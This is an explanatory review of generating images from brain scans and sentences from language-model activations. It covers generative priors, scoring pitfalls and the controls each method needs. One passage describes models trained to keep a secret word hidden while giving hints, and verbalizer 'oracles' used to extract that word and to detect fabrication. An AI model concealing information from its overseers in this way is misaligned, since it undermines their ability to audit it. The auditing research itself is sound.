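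The same year, Miyawaki and colleagues reconstructed pictures without a list of candidates to choose from. Each picture was a 10-by-10 grid of patches, and each patch had one of two contrasts. They trained separate decoders for different locations and combined the predictions. After training on 400 random grids, the system could reconstruct crosses and letters, even though such a grid allows 2¹⁰⁰ patterns, or about 10³⁰. A decoder for the top left corner works the same way whether the corner belongs to a cross or to a random pattern, so the combined decoders can reconstruct pictures that were not in the training set.

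Shen and colleagues (2019) extended this to photographs. They trained decoders on 1,200 photographs to predict, from brain activity, how an image-recognition network would respond to each one. To reconstruct a picture, they adjusted an image until the network's response to it matched the prediction. The method also worked for artificial shapes, which were not in the training set.

Shirakawa and colleagues divide such systems into three parts: a translator, latent features and a generator. The latent features are numbers that describe the picture, such as the contrast of each patch or a network's activations. The translator predicts these features from the voxel values, and the generator turns them into an image.

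Takagi and Nishimoto (2023) used Stable Diffusion as their generator. It is a diffusion model, a network trained to turn random noise into a realistic picture step by step. Their translator predicts two kinds of latent features from a brain scan. One is a compressed version of the image, which gives a rough first picture. The other represents a caption, encoded by CLIP, a network that gives pictures and texts comparable vectors. The method needs human-written captions only to train the translator. Ozcelik and VanRullen's Brain-Diffuser works similarly but also predicts CLIP's features for the image itself.

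Tang and colleagues (2023) used a language model to reconstruct stories that people heard in the scanner. The model proposes ways to continue a sentence, an encoding model predicts the brain activity each would produce, and the system keeps the continuations whose predicted activity best matches the scan. This resembles Kay's method, except that a language model writes the candidates. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026), in *Seeing Without Seeing*, report that such decoding failed when researchers trained the decoder on other people's brain activity or when the participant resisted. The language model was available in those cases too, so it could not have produced the successful results by itself.

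In 2025, Horikawa generated captions from the brain activity of people who were watching or recalling short videos. From this activity, his translator predicts a language model's features for a caption. The system then changes words in a draft caption, keeping the changes that bring its features closer to the prediction. Zhang and colleagues think the captions of recalled videos suggest that people's own descriptions could serve as targets for decoding what they imagine.

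### How a prior can outweigh the scan

A generator produces plausible pictures even without a brain signal. What it would produce with no evidence from the activity is its generative prior. Bayes' rule shows how the prior and the evidence combine:

**P(image | activity) ∝ P(activity | image) × P(image)**

Suppose a system has to decide whether a person was looking at a cross or a dog on a beach. Its prior favours the dog by 9 to 1 because it trained on photographs, and the brain signal favours the cross by 3 to 1. The combined odds are 9 to 3 in favour of the dog, or a probability of 75%. If the person was looking at the cross, a system that samples from these probabilities will still produce a detailed photographic image of the dog three times out of four, and one that always takes the likelier option will do so every time.

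If people really see nine such dogs for every cross, the dog is the better guess. The result misleads when an experimenter deliberately shows a cross, or when someone assumes that the detail in the picture came from the brain. More evidence can overcome the prior. Three independent readings that each favour the cross by 3 to 1 together favour it by 27 to 1, which makes the cross 75% likely even with the 9 to 1 prior against it. Diffusion systems don't usually calculate these odds explicitly, but a strong generator and a weak signal can produce the same kind of error.

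Shirakawa and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why realistic reconstructions used to be more convincing. Suppose 20 of 100 reconstructions are accurate. With an older generator, 18 of the accurate ones and 4 of the inaccurate ones might look realistic, so 82% of the realistic ones would be accurate. If a diffusion model makes all 100 look realistic, only 20% of the realistic ones are accurate.

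### Diffusion systems on unfamiliar pictures

Shirakawa and colleagues tested Takagi and Nishimoto's system and Brain-Diffuser on two datasets, using one participant from each, and compared them with Shen's older method. On the Natural Scenes Dataset, for which the two newer systems were developed, Brain-Diffuser captured the layout and subject of most test pictures. Takagi and Nishimoto's system did slightly worse than in its original paper, but its images still showed what the pictures were about.

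The test images in the second dataset, Deeprecon, are artificial shapes and photographs from categories absent from the training set. The newer systems need captions for training, so the researchers paid online workers to write five for each training photograph. Both systems still produced realistic pictures, but these resembled what the participant had seen much less closely than with the first dataset. Even for simple geometric shapes, the systems produced realistic pictures that differed greatly from the originals. Shen's method gave faithful results on both datasets.

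This comparison has weaknesses. Deeprecon has roughly 8,000 brain samples per person, far fewer than the Natural Scenes Dataset, and the newer systems may need more data. The critics also had a stake in the result, since Kamitani, one of them, helped develop Shen's method, and Deeprecon comes from the same group.

A test within the Natural Scenes Dataset avoids these problems. Its photographs form about 40 clusters based on their captions, each described by a single word such as "giraffe", "airplane" or "tennis". The researchers trained the translator for CLIP features without one cluster, such as skiing, then checked whether its predictions for skiing photographs were closer to that cluster than to any other. For many clusters, accuracy was 0%, below the 2.5% expected from guessing, because the translator placed the photographs in clusters from its training data. It did much better when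 the researchers trained it on the same number of photographs but included the cluster.

### Output dimension collapse

Shirakawa and colleagues trace this failure to a property of linear translators. If the training pictures have latent features y₁, y₂ and so on, the prediction for a new scan is always a weighted sum of them:

**ŷ = m₁y₁ + m₂y₂ + … + mₙyₙ**

The scan affects only the weights m. Suppose three latent features stand for dogs, cars and crosses. If the training set contains only dogs, with features (1, 0, 0), and cars, with features (0, 1, 0), every weighted sum of these features has a zero in third place, so no brain activity could make this translator predict a cross. The researchers call this loss of possible outputs "output dimension collapse".

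Real training sets are not this limited. Zhang and colleagues point out that the formula strictly rules out part of the space only when there are fewer training pictures than latent features. In practice, the penalty on large weights also pulls predictions towards the directions in which the training pictures vary most. If these pictures form a few clusters, the predictions tend to land near them. Nonlinear translators don't follow the formula exactly, though Shirakawa and colleagues suspect that their flexibility makes them even more likely to collapse.

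In simulations, adding clusters to the training set solved the problem, even when the number of examples stayed the same. The number of clusters needed grew in proportion to the number of latent features, so the training set does not have to cover every combination of them. This fits Miyawaki's success with 400 random grids, which varied the contrast at every location.

A common way of scoring reconstructions can hide the collapse. In pairwise identification, the researcher checks whether a reconstruction is more similar to the right picture than to another picture from the test set. Suppose there are k equally common categories, and the system recovers the category but nothing else. It guesses when both pictures come from the same category and succeeds with probability q when they do not. Its expected accuracy is

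**0.5/k + (1 − 1/k)q**

If q is 1, accuracy is 75% with two categories and 95% with ten. A score of 95% could therefore come from a system that recognises "giraffe" and draws any giraffe. In the skiing experiment, pairwise accuracy often stayed above chance even though the translator could not identify the missing cluster.

### Keeping the best of five

Takagi and Nishimoto generated five images for each test picture and displayed the one most similar to the picture the participant had seen. To find out how much this selection contributed, Shirakawa and colleagues shuffled each voxel's values independently among the test pictures, which removed any relation between the activity and the pictures. When they generated five images from each shuffled pattern and kept the best, some of the results still looked convincing.

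If one image in five resembles the target by luck, the best of five will resemble it 67% of the time. The figure depends on how varied the images are. A collapsed translator makes lucky matches more common because its outputs resemble the training pictures, which resemble the test pictures. The experiment shows that selected examples are poor evidence that the system uses real brain activity, but not that the system ignores it.

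Shirakawa and colleagues also tested the generators without brain data, giving them the true latent features of each picture. Shen's method came close to the original. The newer systems produced pictures with similar content but a different appearance, so even a perfect translator from brain activity to features would not make them reproduce the original. Brain-Diffuser's features for the rough first image preserved the picture well, so the loss occurred mainly when the diffusion model redrew it from CLIP features.

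They conclude that the newer systems mostly classify the scan into a known category, and the generator fills in the rest. Developers have since changed how they present or test their results. In a later report, Takagi and Nishimoto showed three images chosen at random from five instead of the best one. Ozcelik and VanRullen had already avoided picking the best image. Kneeland and colleagues introduced a control for the prior in tests of both seen and imagined pictures.

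### Reconstructing what people imagine

NSD-Imagery, a dataset Kneeland and colleagues presented in 2025, contains scans from eight people who had taken part in the Natural Scenes Dataset. They memorised letters that stood for six simple shapes, six photographs and six words. In the scanner, they were given a letter and imagined what it stood for. The researchers trained decoders on brain activity from viewing photographs, then applied them to activity from imagining photographs.

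To test the decoders, 500 raters saw an original picture and chose which of two reconstructions looked more like it. The same system made both, with the same generative prior, but only one was based on the brain activity for that picture; the other used different or random activity. The table shows how often raters chose the right one, with 50% expected from guessing. Zhang and colleagues compiled the figures from two reports, so small differences between systems may reflect differences between the tests.

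| System | Shapes, seen | Shapes, imagined | Photographs, seen | Photographs, imagined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 80.8% | 73.9% | 87.7% | 83.2% |
| MindEye1 | 79.3% | 71.0% | 89.3% | 82.3% |
| MindEye2 | 75.5% | 50.2% | 90.6% | 64.8% |
| Brain-Diffuser | 71.8% | 68.2% | 88.5% | 82.7% |
| Shen's method | 75.9% | 66.8% | 73.2% | 70.0% |
| Takagi and Nishimoto | 49.0% | 57.3% | 50.2% | 48.3% |

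Takagi and Nishimoto's overall scores did not differ significantly from chance for either seen or imagined pictures. When both reconstructions had the same prior, raters could not reliably tell which one came from the right brain activity. The other systems, including Brain-Diffuser, which Shirakawa and colleagues had also criticised, clearly used the activity. But a system could score well by recovering only the category, because the other reconstruction usually came from a different kind of picture. A high score also doesn't mean that the reconstruction looks much like the original, since raters only had to say which of the two was closer.

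MindEye2 was the best system on seen photographs but one of the worst on imagined ones. MIRAGE, which Kneeland and colleagues published in 2026, uses a linear translator, and its performance dropped much less. Imagining produces a weaker and coarser signal in the early visual areas than seeing does. A complicated translator may therefore depend on details that are missing during imagination, although the comparison doesn't prove this.

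The choice of scoring method can also inflate results in imagery research. Koide-Majima and colleagues (2024) combined Shen's approach with a stronger image prior and reported that pairwise identification of imagined photographs rose from 50.4% to 75.6%. However, they scored each system with the similarity measure it had been built to optimise.

No one has yet shown that these systems can reconstruct a new mental picture. In every study in Zhang and colleagues' review that scored a reconstruction against an image, participants were recalling a picture they had already seen. The researchers in those studies also averaged several scans for each imagined picture. When a person invents a scene, there is no original to compare with the reconstruction. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking people to imagine unfamiliar combinations, such as a red circle above a blue square. Researchers could then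 draw the combination themselves and compare the reconstruction with it, without showing the drawing to the participants.

### Language models that describe activations

Verbalizers are language models that turn the activations of another model, the target, into sentences. Like a diffusion system, a verbalizer combines measured activity with a great deal of information from its own training.

Two early methods, Patchscopes and SelfIE, need no extra training if the verbalizer is a copy of the target. The researcher runs the target on a text and stores the activation of the last token. She then gives the verbalizer an unfinished sentence, such as "The name of the city is", and replaces one of its activations with the stored one. She reads the verbalizer's continuation as a description of the stored activation.

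Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a verbalizer instead. Their task, LatentQA, pairs a target model's activations with questions and answers about them. For example, a developer may use the system prompt to tell the target to talk like a pirate. The verbalizer receives only activations from the conversation and learns to answer a question about the assistant's tone.

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained verbalizers on about a million examples of more varied tasks. Besides LatentQA, these included yes-or-no questions about texts and predicting the words just before or after the text that produced the activations. To insert an activation v at a token whose own vector is h, they compute

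**h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖**

The added vector points in the direction of v but is as long as h. If h has length 10 and v is (3, 4), the added vector is (6, 8). The oracle therefore receives the activation's direction but not its original length.

### The same score without activations

Researchers had often tested verbalizers with questions that could be answered from the target's input alone. Suppose the input mentions the United States and the question is about the country's currency. A verbalizer could decode "dollar" from the activations, or it could decode only "United States" and supply the currency from its own training.

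*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) tested this on six kinds of fact, such as countries' currencies and athletes' sports. Its baseline was a language model given the input text and the question, but no activations. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
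| Verbalizer trained on LatentQA | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Input text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

On average, the activations gave the verbalizers no advantage, but the results varied by kind of fact. With Llama, the trained verbalizer did better than the baseline on athletes' sports (0.84 against 0.76) but worse on foods' countries of origin (0.45 against 0.58).

Even the Patchscopes figures depend on lenient scoring. The researchers followed the usual procedure of inserting the activation into each of the verbalizer's layers, and counted a question as correct if any of the outputs contained the answer. This is like keeping the best of five pictures, but with 32 attempts, one for each layer of Llama 3.1 8B. When they took activations from a single layer and inserted them into a single layer, accuracy on the six kinds of fact was only 0.06 to 0.16.

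Li and colleagues next showed that a verbalizer could recover the input text from the activations. They trained a separate model to reconstruct texts from Llama's activations, then gave the reconstructed text and the question to an ordinary copy of Llama. Its answers were right about 64% of the time on average, about the same as the trained verbalizer's. Verbalizers' scores on such questions therefore can't rule out that they work by reconstructing the text, an explanation researchers call text inversion, though the result doesn't prove that they do.

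### When the two models know different facts

To separate the target's knowledge from the verbalizer's, Li and colleagues trained the target on made-up biographies and interviews that the verbalizer never received. These texts described invented people, each with a country of origin and five preferences, such as a favourite food and a favourite sport. In one version, these attributes fitted common associations with the person's name. In a second, the researchers shuffled the attributes among people, and in a third, they invented both the names and the attributes.

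On the first version, the trained verbalizer named the right country 72% of the time, but a model that saw only the text was right 36% of the time, since names alone can suggest a country. After shuffling, the verbalizer's accuracy fell to 3%, and its answers matched the original facts better than the shuffled facts the target had learned. The verbalizer had evidently relied on its own associations, much as an image generator might draw a dog when the scan data better match a cross. On the version with invented attributes, neither verbalization method gave any correct answers.

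They also tested the reverse case, teaching invented facts to the verbalizer and using a target that had never seen them. A faithful description would contain none of these facts. The trained verbalizer still gave the invented answers in 12% to 45% of cases, depending on the attribute, and Patchscopes did so in 24% to 50%. Some of these could be lucky guesses, because each attribute had at most ten possible answers, but the verbalizer could have learned the invented facts only from its own training.

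These experiments show that verbalizers can report facts the target doesn't have. They are weaker evidence that verbalizers miss facts the target does have, because those facts may be hard to find in the activations. When Li and colleagues trained ordinary probes on a larger set of invented people, the probes were right only 18% to 38% of the time, about as often as the verbalizers.

Karvonen and colleagues make a similar point in defence of their oracles. In their own version of the shuffled test, with 100 invented people, oracles for the open models were right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained verbalizer, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%. The open models themselves answered over 80% of direct questions correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions. If a model can use a fact for only one kind of question, its activations may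 not contain the fact in a form that is easy to read. Part of the oracles' advantage, though, comes from training, which teaches a verbalizer to give sensible answers in the right format, rather than from information in the activations.

### Secrets that are missing from the text

Karvonen and colleagues' best evidence comes from questions that nobody could answer from the input text. Other researchers had trained 20 copies of Gemma 2 9B to play a guessing game, each with its own secret word. The copies gave hints but never said the word, and the prompts did not contain it, so the oracle could not find it by recovering the text. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. It named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals.

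*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes an even clearer test of text inversion. Three copies of a model, each trained on a different secret word, received the same text. A verbalizer trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each copy. Since the text and the verbalizer were the same, the difference must have come from the activations.

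With an accuracy of 21%, the oracle was also usually wrong. Karvonen and colleagues warn that it often guesses, because it was not trained to express uncertainty. Not every task requires activations, either. They found that an oracle could detect when a model was making things up, but prompting a model also worked well. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) still lists text inversion as an obstacle to evaluating oracles, and proposes better training conversations and using activations from more layers and tokens.

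### Rebuilding the activation from its description

LatentQA needs questions with known answers. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) avoids this requirement by training two language models together. The first describes an activation in words, and the second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that lead to accurate reconstructions. Anthropic explains on its website that the researchers can't directly check a description's accuracy because they don't know what the activation encodes.

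The reconstructions accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations, so a typical error was still 45% to 63% of an activation's typical distance from the average. Even a perfect reconstruction would not rule out text inversion, because a description that repeated the text the target read could be enough to rebuild the activation. The activation depends only on that text and the target's weights, and the second model starts as a copy of the target's early and middle layers.

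The descriptions can also be false. For instance, a description might say that a text about a historical dynasty mentions a particular king when it doesn't. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually fit the theme of the text, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), false claims did not become rarer during training. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) report changes to the method that reduce false claims. They also found that long training can make the descriptions worse for some auditing tasks.

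Interventions give some independent support for these descriptions. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to write the second line of a rhyme, the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description, along with related words, then rebuilt activations from the original and edited descriptions and added the difference to the model's activation. About half the time, the model then ended the line with a word that fitted the edited description. This is evidence that the original description captured something the model used to plan its rhyme, though the description also missed or distorted some of the plan.

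Descriptions can be useful even when they are not reliable. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user for a native Russian speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the questions but not the answers into English. Because the researchers could confirm the lead in the training data, they did not have to trust the descriptions.

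### Controls for generated images and text

Researchers who generate pictures from brain scans or sentences from a neural network's activations need three controls. The permutation tests used for ordinary decoders can't replace these controls, because a generator can produce convincing output from activity unrelated to the target.

| Control | Pictures from brain activity | Sentences from activations |
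|---|---|---|
| Shuffled activity | Give the finished system a scan from another trial and keep everything else the same. | Give the verbalizer activations from another text and ask the same question. |
| Input-only baseline | If a cue tells people what to imagine, give the generator the cue without a scan. | Give a language model the text and the question without activations. |
| Unfamiliar test content | Test on categories or shapes that are absent from the training set. | Test on facts that the target has learned and the verbalizer has not. |

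Zhang and colleagues propose measuring how far a score falls when the system receives the wrong scan. Suppose a system scores 80% with the right scans, 60% with scans of other pictures from the same category, and 50%, which is chance, with scans from other categories. Of the 30 points above chance, 10 depend only on the category and 20 depend on something more specific to the picture. Testing only with wrong scans from other categories would not separate these two parts. Nobody has yet tested the measure on independent data. Of ten imagery studies that Zhang and colleagues checked, one fully reported a suitable control of this kind and five partly reported one.

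Shuffling alone is not enough to test a verbalizer. A verbalizer that only reconstructs the input text will give a different answer when it receives activations from another text, so it will seem to pass. The input-only baseline can expose this. For facts stored in the target's weights, researchers can also keep the text the same and change the target, as in the test with three secret words.
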